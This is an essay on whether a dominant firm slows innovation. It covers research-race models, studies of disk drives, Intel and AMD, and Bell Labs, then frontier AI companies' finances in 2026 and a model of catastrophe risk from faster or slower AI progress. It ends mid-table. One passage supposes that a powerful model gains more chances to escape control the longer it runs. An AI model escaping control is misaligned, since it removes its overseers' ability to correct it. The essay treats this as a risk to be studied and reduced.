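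Vickers also models a race to complete three stages. A firm with one stage left does the most research when its rival also has one left. If the rival has two left, the firm cuts its research by 43 percent, and if the rival has three left, by about 75 percent. Vickers assumes firms don't mind waiting for the prize, so his model probably overstates how much the leader slows down. A firm that wanted the prize sooner would keep up more of its research even with no rival behind it.

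A large lead may also change what the follower does. *Two Ways to the Top* models a follower that switches to a long-shot technology once it falls far enough behind. If the technology works, the follower overtakes the leader. A leader that eases off because other followers are falling back can therefore still lose to one that takes this risk.

There is also some evidence that followers keep trying. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies from 1995 to 2004 in which firms that were behind tried to catch up. Being the challenger increased a firm's incentive to innovate, and defending a position reduced it. That fits Reinganum's model better than models in which followers drop out.

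Most industries have one race after another, and winning one affects the next. Vickers shows that the leader can keep winning if competition between the firms' products is so fierce that the firm with the worse technology earns nothing. With gentler competition, the firm that is behind can have more to gain each time, and the firms take turns leading. Even when competition is fierce, though, the leader has to win every race to stay ahead, and what it pays each time depends on what its rival would have earned by winning.

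### When can a leader afford to slow down?

In these models, a leader can slow down without losing its place only if nobody else can make the innovation, as Arrow assumed, or if the followers have given up and can't leapfrog it.

A leader whose followers have given up still needs to maintain its capacity for research. In Harris and Vickers's race, followers stay out because the leader would speed up if they came back. A leader that sold its chips or lost its researchers could no longer do that, and the followers would have a reason to return. The models also leave out any risk of catastrophe that the firms share, which might give followers a separate reason to hold back.

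A leader may also slow down because it underrates the threat, which is easy to do when a new technology's potential is still unclear. *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change* (Schivardi and Schneider, 2008) models an incumbent and a startup that must learn how good a new technology is while developing it. A leader that judged such a technology by its first results might see no danger until the startup had a better product.

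For the drastic invention, a leader that wrongly believes it has no rival chooses a success rate of 0.244 instead of 0.464. The entrant sees this and responds with a rate of 0.419. The chance that the entrant invents first and displaces the leader rises from 51 percent to 63 percent. The invention takes 18 months on average, compared with 13 if the leader had known about the entrant and 49 if it really had no rival.

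## Did dominant firms in other industries innovate more slowly?

Some did, but their industries didn't always slow down with them. Established makers of hard disk drives adopted a new generation of drives later than newcomers, which is consistent with the replacement effect. In computer processors, however, one study estimates that Intel would have innovated slightly faster without its only serious competitor.

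The first finding compares established firms with newcomers, and the second tracks the best product anyone sells. Only the second is direct evidence of whether a frontier slows, because newcomers can advance it while the old leader hesitates.

### Do established firms move later than newcomers?

Hard disk makers went through five sizes of disk in about two decades, from 14 inches down to 2.5, and each new size brought in new companies. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tracked these companies using the industry's annual trade reports. Only about half of the firms established in one size moved to the next, and those that did moved about two years later than the newcomers.

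Igami's main analysis covers the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. The replacement effect, which he calls cannibalization, gives an established firm a reason to wait. The change might also cost it more than it would cost a newcomer. But the chance to preempt rivals gives the established firm a reason to move sooner.

To separate these motives, Igami estimated a model from drive prices, sales and each firm's decisions to adopt, enter or leave. He measured the delay by comparing the share of newcomers that had adopted by each year with the share of established firms. In the estimated model, the gap averaged 10.3 percentage points over the first half of the period. He then removed one motive at a time:

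- Without cannibalization, the gap fell to 5.3 points. Igami simulated this by splitting each established firm into two independent companies, one that sold old drives and one that was free to develop new ones.
- Without preemption, it grew to 16.5 points. Here the firms treated the industry's development as something they couldn't influence.
- With equal adoption costs for everyone, it grew to 51.7 points.

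Cannibalization therefore explains about half of the delay. In the published version, Igami (2017) raises this to at least 57 percent.

The third result means that the established firms were late despite having lower costs. Igami puts the cost of adopting at about $2.0 billion for an established firm and $4.6 billion for a newcomer. These estimates are the weakest part of the study. The newcomer's figure includes the cost of entering the business, and it could recover $4.0 billion by selling its business. The estimates also depend on how much firms value future profit. Igami assumes that they value next year's profit at 88 percent of this year's, but at 82 percent, the established firms have the higher cost.

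Established firms' efforts to preempt rivals were concentrated in a short period. An established firm's estimated chance of adopting the new 3.5-inch drives rose to 37 percent a year as 1988 approached, when demand for them was about to take off. It then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the drives, and one more could hardly expect to profit. Complacency therefore doesn't explain why firms that had been hurrying to adopt soon gave up.

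### Does the whole industry slow down?

A gap between established firms and newcomers can be wide even in a fast-moving industry. Another of Igami's simulations helps show whether competition changed the industry's pace. In it, a single company controls the whole market and adopts the 3.5-inch drive in 1986. In reality, the Scottish firm Rodime was producing the drives in volume by 1983, so competition seems to have brought them forward by about three years.

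Those three years may not have been worth much. Igami also simulated a planner who wanted the best result for customers and producers together, and the planner also chose 1986. Few people wanted the drives before then, and the cost of adopting them was falling by about 6 percent a year. In the competitive version, so many firms adopted that their combined costs reached $39.5 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for the planner. Competition can therefore make an industry move faster than is best for customers and producers together, even when the product is harmless.

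*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) found evidence of the opposite in processors. It studied Intel and AMD, which together sold about 95 percent of the processors in personal computers. The paper used quarterly figures for 1993 to 2004 on prices, sales, costs, research spending and chip speed to estimate what customers would pay for a faster chip and how much research it took to make one. It then simulated the industry with different competitors.

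In the simulations, a chip either stays the same or improves by 20 percent each quarter. The second column below gives the quarterly chance that the industry's best chip improves. The last column gives the time the best chip takes to double in performance at that rate.

| Simulated industry | Chance of improvement per quarter | Research spending per quarter | Months to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 60% | $830 million | 19.0 |
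| Intel alone | 62% | $1,672 million | 18.3 |
| Intel against an equal copy of itself | 50% | $652 million | 22.8 |
| The same, but neither can learn from the other | 44% | $486 million | 26.0 |
| A planner | 87% | $6,672 million | 13.1 |

Without AMD, the frontier would have moved 4.2 percent faster, shortening the doubling time by less than a month. Intel would have spent twice what the two companies spent combined for this small gain.

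A processor monopolist would still have a reason to innovate because processors last for years. People kept their computers for a little over three years, and 82 percent of purchases in 2004 were replacements. As a monopolist, Intel would still have had to compete with every chip it had already sold, and could only do so by offering something much better. It could also have charged about 50 percent more for the upgrade. The disk drive monopolist in Igami's model doesn't compete with its past sales, because computer makers in the model buy new drives every year regardless of what they bought before. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

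Goettler and Gordon's result depends on most buyers replacing old chips. If enough first-time buyers had kept arriving, Intel could have sold to them without improving its chips so quickly, and a monopoly would have innovated more slowly than two competing firms.

Their fourth simulation comes closest to a complacent slowdown. Two equal firms can't learn from each other, so a firm that falls behind struggles to recover. They compete hard at first. Once one firm's chip is about 3.6 times as good as the other's, the loser stops doing research, and the winner eases off until its chance of improving its chip is below 50 percent per quarter. The winner then improves more slowly than a true monopolist would, because the loser still sells its old chip, which limits what the winner can charge for a better one.

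If firms learn from each other as easily as Goettler and Gordon estimate they do in the real industry, neither firm gives up. Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other, and the follower found it easier to improve because the leader had already shown how (economists call this a spillover). But easy learning also weakens the leader's incentive to innovate, because its lead doesn't last. The industry innovates fastest when firms learn from each other, but less easily than Intel and AMD did. When they learn about 40 percent as easily, two equal firms outpace a monopoly by 11 percent.

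AMD was present throughout the data, so the comparison between Intel with and without AMD rests entirely on the model, and a formal statistical test rejects the model as an exact description of the industry. For example, the model puts Intel in the lead 93 percent of the time, when the true figure was 83 percent. The raw data contain one small hint about complacency, which is that both firms tended to improve faster after quarters in which the gap between them was wide. A complacent leader would do the opposite, but the pattern is weak enough to be chance.

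In later work on disk drives, Igami and Uetake (2016) studied the industry as it shrank from a dozen global makers to three. They found that innovation increased with the number of competitors and then leveled off. They concluded that regulators should start blocking mergers once five or fewer firms remain. Their findings suggest that losing one of ten competitors would slow innovation only a little, while losing one of three could slow it a lot.

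### Level rivals and discouraged followers

Another possibility is that more competition speeds up innovation when competition is weak and slows it down when competition is already strong. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, found this pattern in British industry. They counted the patents of 311 listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, treating thin margins as a sign of fierce competition. Their results are for whole industries, so they don't separate leaders from followers.

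Patenting was highest in industries where the average margin was about 5 percent of sales. The fitted curve implies that an industry with 10 percent margins would patent about 36 percent less than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44 percent less.

Innovation can also change competition, for instance when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, including Thatcher-era privatizations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority. They got nearly the same curve. They also got an inverted U when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but far fewer companies reported their spending and the result was not statistically significant.

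To explain the curve, they imagine an industry with two firms that are either level or one step apart. Level firms that compete fiercely earn almost nothing, so each has a strong reason to escape the competition by getting ahead. A follower can only draw level in one step, so it has little reason to try if level firms earn almost nothing. Stronger competition therefore speeds up innovation by level firms and discourages it among followers.

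Let π be the leader's profit as a share of the industry's revenue, and h the rate at which a follower copies the leader without doing any research. Let Δ stand for competition between level firms. It runs from 0.5, when they collude perfectly and split the leader's profit, to 1, when they undercut each other until neither earns anything. If firms don't mind waiting for their profits, each level firm succeeds at the rate

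n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

and a follower's own research succeeds at the rate

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

A higher Δ raises n₀, and a higher n₀ lowers n₋₁. Suppose each innovation halves production costs, which makes π equal to 0.5, and that h is 0.3 a year:

| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's success rate | Follower's catch-up rate, including copying | Share of time level | Frontier steps per year |
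|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 42% | 0.393 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.395 |

When competition is weak, the two firms are often level and don't try very hard to get ahead. When it is strong, one firm soon gets ahead, and progress then stalls for a long time until the other catches up. The frontier moves fastest when competition is moderate, though in this example the difference is only about 2 percent.

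The leader in this model never innovates, so once one firm is ahead, the best technology doesn't improve until the other catches up. Aghion and colleagues assume that whenever a leader takes another step, its follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The leader can therefore never be more than one step ahead and gains nothing by innovating further. Because the model assumes complete complacency, its inverted U isn't evidence that real leaders relax.

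The inverted U depends heavily on this assumption. Goettler and Gordon built a similar model in which leaders could pull further ahead. Stronger competition still made level firms innovate faster and followers innovate more slowly, but it also made leaders innovate faster, so the inverted U disappeared. When they added products that last for years, followers innovated faster too.

The British data are also a poor guide to monopolies. Half of the observations had margins below about 5 percent, so the low-competition side of the curve describes industries that were moderately profitable. A company that dominated its market and could charge what it liked would be far outside the range where the curve is reliable.

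### Bell Labs on both sides

People who think that monopolies are good for research often point to Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947. It belonged to the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network. Telephone customers had no other provider, so Bell could pay for research that might not earn anything for decades. A company in a price war could not have done that, so on this view, breaking up a rich, dominant company could slow progress.

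Regulation may have helped Bell's research. Regulators limited what Bell could earn, and Alchian and Kessel expected companies under such limits to have slack in their spending. A company can use that slack to fund a physics laboratory as easily as large offices.

The case against Bell is that it kept others from using its inventions. The US government sued Bell for allegedly shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. A 1956 order settled the lawsuit by requiring Bell to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones.

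Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how much other inventors later built on Bell's patents with how much they built on closely matched patents that Bell didn't own. The order raised innovation based on Bell's patents by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues report that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated the telephone business, and a free patent was probably not much use to an equipment maker whose largest potential customer made its own equipment.

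The 17 percent figure covers only inventions that built on Bell's patents, so it doesn't measure how fast Bell or the industry as a whole innovated. Some of the people behind those inventions might otherwise have invented something else. Still, the figure suggests that a dominant firm can hold back progress by keeping its results to itself, even if its own research doesn't slow.

The 1956 order left Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly that paid for it intact. The government didn't break up the company until 1984, so we can't learn from the order what a breakup does to research. Goettler and Gordon's simulation of Intel competing against an equal copy of itself is a rough substitute. Two equal Intels advance the technological frontier about 20 percent more slowly than a single one does, which supports Bell's defenders. But the single Intel spends more on research because it can charge more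 for a better chip, not because it is rich.

So it matters why a leader is secure. A leader whose customers can't leave may have both the money and the incentive to keep innovating. But if a leader is secure because nobody else can use its discoveries, forcing it to share them would speed up everyone else and undermine the goal of slowing progress at the frontier.

### When the product helps to build its successor

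Some of the reasons behind these results apply poorly to AI. Intel's incentive to innovate as a monopolist came from customers who already owned a chip and would keep it unless the new one was much better. AI companies mostly sell access to their models by the month or by usage, so a customer who stops paying has no old model to fall back on. They also have many first-time buyers. Both differences make an AI company with a secure lead more likely to slow down than Intel would have been.

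The disk makers Igami studied also shared an industry-wide plan for the next size of drive, so each firm only had to decide when to build it. A firm can safely postpone a step when it knows what the step is and roughly what it will cost. An AI company that stops looking for the next advance knows less about what it is passing up and how close others are to finding it.

The biggest difference between AI and these older industries is that AI companies also use their models for research, whereas a better disk drive did very little to help its maker design the next one. In all of these studies, a firm gains from a better product by selling or licensing it. A leading AI company that stopped improving its models would lose a better research tool as well as the sales. The replacement effect doesn't apply to the tool, because faster research doesn't replace any profit the company already earns. Evidence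 from the older industries therefore probably understates how much a leading AI company has to gain by continuing to improve its models.

Faster research also makes the same lead in time look larger. Suppose two AI companies follow the same path six months apart. The first generation of models takes six months to build, and each later generation takes 10 percent less time than the one before because the models do more of the work. When the leader finishes its tenth generation, it is more than two generations ahead instead of one, so its lead looks much more secure if judged by its products. But the follower is still only six months behind and would catch up if the leader stopped for six months.

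## Do frontier AI companies fit the theory?

A secure leader has a reason to slow down if its next product would replace a profit it already earns and that profit is large compared with what the next product could bring in. In late 2026, no frontier AI company is secure, and only Google has a large profit to protect.

### Is there a profit to protect?

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times its level a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes these figures from the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on short-term contracts for computing power, which cost much more than long-term ones. Without a charge of about $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity, it would have made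 an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating profit, which also leaves out stock-based pay, was about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue.

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) reports that this loss excludes another $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. OpenAI's adjusted loss should therefore be compared with Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, not with its loss of $567 million.

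A company can report an overall loss and still have profits to protect. The old profit in Arrow's argument is what the existing product earns before the company pays for research on the next one. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from serving customers and spends $12 billion on research. It reports a loss of $2 billion, but a new product could still replace the $10 billion. If the company felt secure, it could cut research to $4 billion and report a profit of $6 billion.

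It is uncertain how much today's models earn in this sense. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, noted that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which would leave almost no profit to replace. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think the companies lose money mainly because they invest heavily in research and growth, not because their earlier models were unprofitable. Anthropic's adjusted margin is now positive even after research costs, which favors the second view, while OpenAI's results are consistent with either.

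Google has the kind of profit Arrow had in mind. It earns roughly $100 billion or more a year, largely from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could replace some of those searches. Goldstein and Salib point out that in 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in AI. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway, and Google had its own chatbot but held it back. This fits the replacement effect, but it also fits Korinek and Vipra's simpler explanation that the rapid rise of language models took Google by surprise.

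Even for Google, the effect applies to only part of its AI work, because a model that writes software doesn't replace search advertising. Meta, which earns its money from social media advertising, has given its Llama models away because doing so didn't threaten that income.

### Is the prize small enough for the old profit to matter?

Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies that each have revenue of $10 trillion a year by 2045. Fierce competition leaves each with only 1 percent of that as profit, or $100 billion. If they kept 15 percent, as Anthropic does now on its adjusted figures, each would earn $1.5 trillion.

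The table shows how long the replacement effect would delay a company with no rivals, compared with one that had no old profit to lose. The calculation assumes that the new system would completely replace the old profit. It uses Ruble's rule for when to invest and an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Goldstein and Salib, that training costs halve every eight months. Anthropic's adjusted profit is about $10 billion a year, and Google's profit is closer to $100 billion.

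| Yearly profit from the new system | Delay if the old profit is $10 billion | Delay if the old profit is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5 weeks | Never builds it |
| $500 billion | 1 week | 11 weeks |
| $1.5 trillion | 2 days | 3.5 weeks |

Anthropic's delay is short even in the future with thin margins. If AI replaced Google's entire existing business in that future, Google would do all the work and still have the same $100 billion. But Google can't keep search as it is while other companies offer the alternative.

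Investors seem to expect a very large prize. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, and Anthropic was aiming to list at $1.4 trillion. An investor who wanted a 10 percent return would pay only about $100 billion for a constant profit of $10 billion a year. So at least nine-tenths of Anthropic's target valuation depends on profits it doesn't earn yet. Some of those profits could come from selling its current models to more people, but it would struggle to do that for long if its rivals' models kept getting better.

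### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone built a second factory, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of their factory. If frontier AI worked like this, the industry might end up with one secure leader.

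Frontier AI companies seemed to fit the theory in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most advanced models would probably be highly concentrated. But by November 2024, 16 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding.

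Korinek and Vipra still saw a growing tendency towards natural monopoly. A model costs a lot to train but little to run, and the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice. The cost of the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly tripled every year over 15 years. If the market grows more slowly than that, it can support fewer and fewer companies. They compare this with the online platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few very profitable survivors.

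However, they also point out that the market is growing, and they couldn't tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Recent revenue figures suggest that the market is growing faster than costs. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier. If training costs are still only tripling each year, the market has room for more companies than it did a year ago.

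Goldstein and Salib reject the natural monopoly argument. They say training costs are not high relative to the size of the market. A training run for GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion, but OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that staying close behind the leader is cheap. If training costs halve every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $350 million to match in a year and $125 million in two. A small improvement at the frontier takes much more computing power, so a follower can save most of the money by settling for a slightly weaker model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research, and it was far better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railroad whose rivals could lay the same track at a price that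 halved every eight months.

Goldstein and Salib's comparison of costs shows that staying six months behind is cheap, but it leaves out too much of what a company would have to spend to take the lead. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss imply that it spent about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Part of that went on serving customers, but a company at the frontier clearly has to pay for much more than one successful training run. It has to hire researchers, run experiments that fail, and secure chips that its rivals may have already reserved.

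So the two papers disagree less about today's market than their conclusions suggest. A handful of companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and many more can follow. The followers alone would make it risky for a leader to stop improving its models, because free or cheap copies of what it sells could arrive within months.

### Can a leader hold on to its customers?

A leader might be secure even with good rivals if customers found it hard to leave. Korinek and Vipra expect habit to protect a dominant company, because many users won't bother to try another service. They see less danger from network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.

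A company could also use data from its customers to train a better model, which would attract more customers. Goldstein and Salib think this matters much less than it used to. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. This method depends more on good problems than on users.

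In practice, customers don't seem very attached to any one company. OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By the second quarter of 2026, Dina reports, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. OpenAI then cut its prices aggressively, and its revenue rose by almost 50 percent in a quarter. Over the same period, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million. These figures don't prove that many people switched, since new customers probably explain much of the growth at both companies. But a company whose customers couldn't easily leave would have had less need to cut its prices. Many customers may also pay for several models, because each is better at different things.

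Rivals can learn from a leader's product through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A follower can buy access to the leader's model, collect a large number of its answers and train its own model on them. It then gets some of the benefit of the leader's research for the price of an ordinary customer account. The leader can ban this in its terms of service and block suspicious accounts, but any answer it sells could still be used for training. It can fully protect a model only by not releasing it, which means giving up the revenue from selling it.

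### What would barriers to entry change?

If no rival could replace the leader, perhaps because the leader controlled the supply of chips or held the only license to train frontier models, it would no longer have a reason to preempt rivals, and only Arrow's replacement effect would remain.

Reinganum's model of a research race can separate the two. In the earlier example, the leader already makes a profit of 400 a year, and the drastic invention is worth 2,025 a year. The table gives the leader's success rate per year for that invention and for one worth ten times as much, with the same made-up research costs.

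| Yearly profit from the invention | Leader facing an entrant | Leader with no rival | No rival and no old profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,025 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 20,250 | 4.53 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

The replacement effect is the difference between the last two columns. It slows the leader by 13 percent for the smaller prize and by only 1 percent for the larger one. But removing the entrant slows the leader by 47 percent for the smaller prize and 77 percent for the larger. (If research on the larger prize also cost ten times as much, the figure would be 42 percent.)

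The leader slows down so much because, in this model, doubling the success rate quadruples the cost of research. A company in a race pays for the extra speed because it might otherwise lose everything, but without rivals it can save money by taking longer. Anthropic's short-term computing contracts may be an example of this cost. A company that felt safe from rivals could have waited for its cheaper long-term capacity, although Anthropic may have needed some of the extra chips to serve its customers.

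The case for a complacent slowdown is therefore stronger than the replacement effect alone suggests, but it depends even more on the dominant company being secure from competitors. The barriers have to stop the companies already close behind as well as newcomers. If a government licensed only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, newcomers would no longer be a threat, but the three companies could keep racing each other.

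### Does a stronger model pay if nobody buys it?

As a research tool, a new model escapes the replacement effect, because the company can go on selling the old one.

Suppose an established company spends $20 billion a year on research, and a new internal model would let it do the same work for $15 billion. The company saves $5 billion a year, whether its existing products earn nothing or $100 billion. A newcomer that spends $1 billion on research would save only $250 million with the same model. So the established company has more to gain here, unlike in Arrow's comparison.

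This exception is limited because faster research is valuable only if the company wants the results. If it plans to use them in a better product for the same customers, that product will still replace the old one. A monopolist in no hurry to replace its own product could take the $5 billion as savings and continue at its old pace. The exception is strongest when the research leads to products, such as new drugs, in markets where the company earns nothing yet.

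Internal models could also make a company secure. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the company with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. They think the leader could eventually pull far enough ahead to dominate the market, as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. Google said in 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, so the loop had already begun in a modest way. But a company that became secure this way would have done so by constantly improving its research tools, and it would have good reason to continue.

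### Could a leader afford a quiet life?

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. These commitments don't oblige it to do capability research, because it can use the chips to serve customers or study safety. But it needs much more revenue to meet these commitments, and while it has rivals, it will probably need better models to get that revenue. Using spare chips for research also costs little extra once it has paid for them.

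Anthropic has some room to slow down. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so an operating loss of $567 million a quarter does not threaten its survival. OpenAI's losses are much larger, so it depends more on investors who expect growth.

Investors have less control over these companies than over most. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit, and OpenAI committed in 2024 to becoming one. Korinek and Vipra doubt that OpenAI acts purely to maximize profit, though it still has to earn enough to pay for its computing power. This structure was meant to protect managers who put the mission first, so it makes a deliberate slowdown easier to defend than a complacent one, though it might also protect managers who became lazy.

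The risk of losing staff would also make a quiet life difficult. Korinek and Vipra note that AI researchers want to work where they have enough computing power to build the best models, and that companies use access to chips to recruit them. If a leader cut capability research to save money, some of its best researchers might leave for a rival and take what they know with them. Meta has reportedly offered pay packages of $100 million to attract engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers worried about safety might prefer to stay at a company that slowed down, but probably only if it slowed down for safety reasons.

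Beliefs about the technology also discourage slowing down. Several leading companies, including OpenAI, aim to build AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. People who think they are close to this goal are unlikely to see their current product as good enough. They may also be too impatient to take the slower, cheaper route that a monopolist in Reinganum's model would choose.

### What would make a company secure?

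Anthropic leads on most public measures, but its profit is small compared with what it could still gain, and its rivals are close. OpenAI has even less reason to be complacent, since it is behind on revenue and losing money quickly. Google has a large profit to protect and doesn't need outside investors to fund its AI research. It would fit the theory best if it had no serious competitors, but it does have them, and slowing down would leave its search business exposed.

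Any of these companies would become secure only if its closest rivals dropped out and nobody else could replace them. A shake-out like the one Korinek and Vipra describe could start if investors stopped paying for OpenAI's losses. That would still leave Anthropic and Google, and one of them, or a newcomer, could hire OpenAI's researchers and take over its chips. Igami and Uetake's results suggest that progress might slow with only two competitors left, but two companies racing each other would still not be complacent.

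Government policy could make a leader more or less secure. Korinek and Vipra suggest making it easier for customers to switch, requiring companies to share some data and research results, and encouraging open-source models, though they note that the last two could create safety risks. All three would make it harder for a leader to slow down. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now because they think its current concentration may be close to ideal for innovation. They sympathize with worries about catastrophic AI risk but treat them as separate from market power. If slower progress is safer, though, the two issues are connected, because a market that is close to ideal for innovation works against a slowdown.

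The technology could also mature, so that each new model was only slightly better than the last. A leader's existing profit would then be large compared with what it could gain from the next model, and the replacement effect would start to matter. But the effect would be strongest when the next model was only a small improvement, and probably not much more dangerous than the one before.

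## Is slower progress safer if nobody spends more on safety?

Slower progress is probably somewhat safer even if nobody spends more on safety, but only if existing safety work continues and its results still apply to stronger models. In the main scenario of Gan's model, a developer that halves its capability research and gives the spare computing power to customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 66 percent. If it puts that computing power into safety research instead, the probability falls to 29 percent.

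These figures are for a single developer with no rivals, so nobody can overtake it while it slows down.

### Danger from waiting and danger from moving up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction between state hazard and step hazard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having a powerful model at all. It builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, because the model has more chances to escape control the longer a company runs it. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long the advance takes.

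Suppose a company builds ten generations of models, one a month. Each month of running a model adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, and each new generation adds 0.03. The total is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, which gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. At half speed, the company builds the same ten generations but runs models for twenty months instead of ten. The total rises to 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, or a 39 percent chance.

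Now suppose each month of safety research removes 10 percent of all later danger. At full speed, the state hazard adds up to 0.065 and the step hazard to 0.195. At half speed, the state hazard still rises to 0.088, but the step hazard falls to 0.139 because the company knows more by the time it takes each step. The chance of catastrophe falls from 23 percent to 20 percent.

Delay adds state hazard because it means more months of exposure. It reduces step hazard only if people gain new safety knowledge in the meantime. Slower progress is safer overall only if that reduction outweighs the added state hazard.

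### Gan's takeoff model

Gan puts both kinds of danger into one equation:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

- **F** is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses human scientists in every field.
- **h(F)** is the state hazard per month of having a model of capability F.
- **k(F)** is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and **speed** is the capability gained per month.
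- **S** is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero. The factor e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains, so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

At full speed, with 5 percent of computing power going to safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month. Over a year, S grows by about 1.03, which multiplies the hazard at every later level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

At the start of the scenario, state and step hazard are each about 0.24 percent a month. If the company paused capability research for a year and kept up its safety research, the step hazard would stop at once and the state hazard would fall to about 0.08 percent a month. Without a pause, the total hazard reaches 1.2 a month by the end, high enough to make a catastrophe more likely than not within a month. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.

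The factor of 0.36 is based on a forecast, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, as Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He started from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside risk assessors and government limits would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. He treated that system as a one-year pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore shows only what follows if the forecasters are about right, and can't be used as evidence that delay works.

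If safety knowledge doesn't grow, slowing down adds danger at every research share in Gan's scenario. But a moderate slowdown does little harm. Halving capability research raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to only 77 percent, because by the time the company reaches the most dangerous levels, it has so many more chips that it spends only about an eighth longer at each.

Slowing down can also backfire when safety research has only a small effect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that already puts about 15 percent of its computing power into safety. Slowing that company's capability research no longer reduces the hazard if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as in the paper's main scenario.

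### What is a month of delay worth?

Gan calculates the value of a one-month pause as the knowledge gained in that month, multiplied by the cumulative hazard still ahead, minus the state hazard of waiting. At the start of the scenario, with safety research at its usual level, this is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

The pause lowers the cumulative hazard of 1.386 by about 0.117. Waiting adds little risk because the first model isn't very dangerous, and what the company learns in that time reduces the risk at every later step.

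The same month is worth less later on. Less hazard remains for the knowledge to reduce, and the model the company is holding has become more dangerous. From about month 16 of 18, a pause does more harm than good. If the company spends the pause serving customers and does no dedicated safety research, that point comes a month earlier. (This calculation assumes the company resumes at its old pace, which the growing number of chips may make unlikely.)

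A company's lead may look largest late in the process, after AI has sped up research. If the company slows down out of complacency then, a month of delay helps less than it would have earlier.

### What happens to the spare computing power?

A complacent leader that halved its capability research would probably use the spare computing power to serve customers. The table gives the results of Gan's model for this case and some alternatives. The last two columns use his high and low scenarios for the danger at full speed.

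| What the company does | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Catastrophe, high scenario | Catastrophe, low scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
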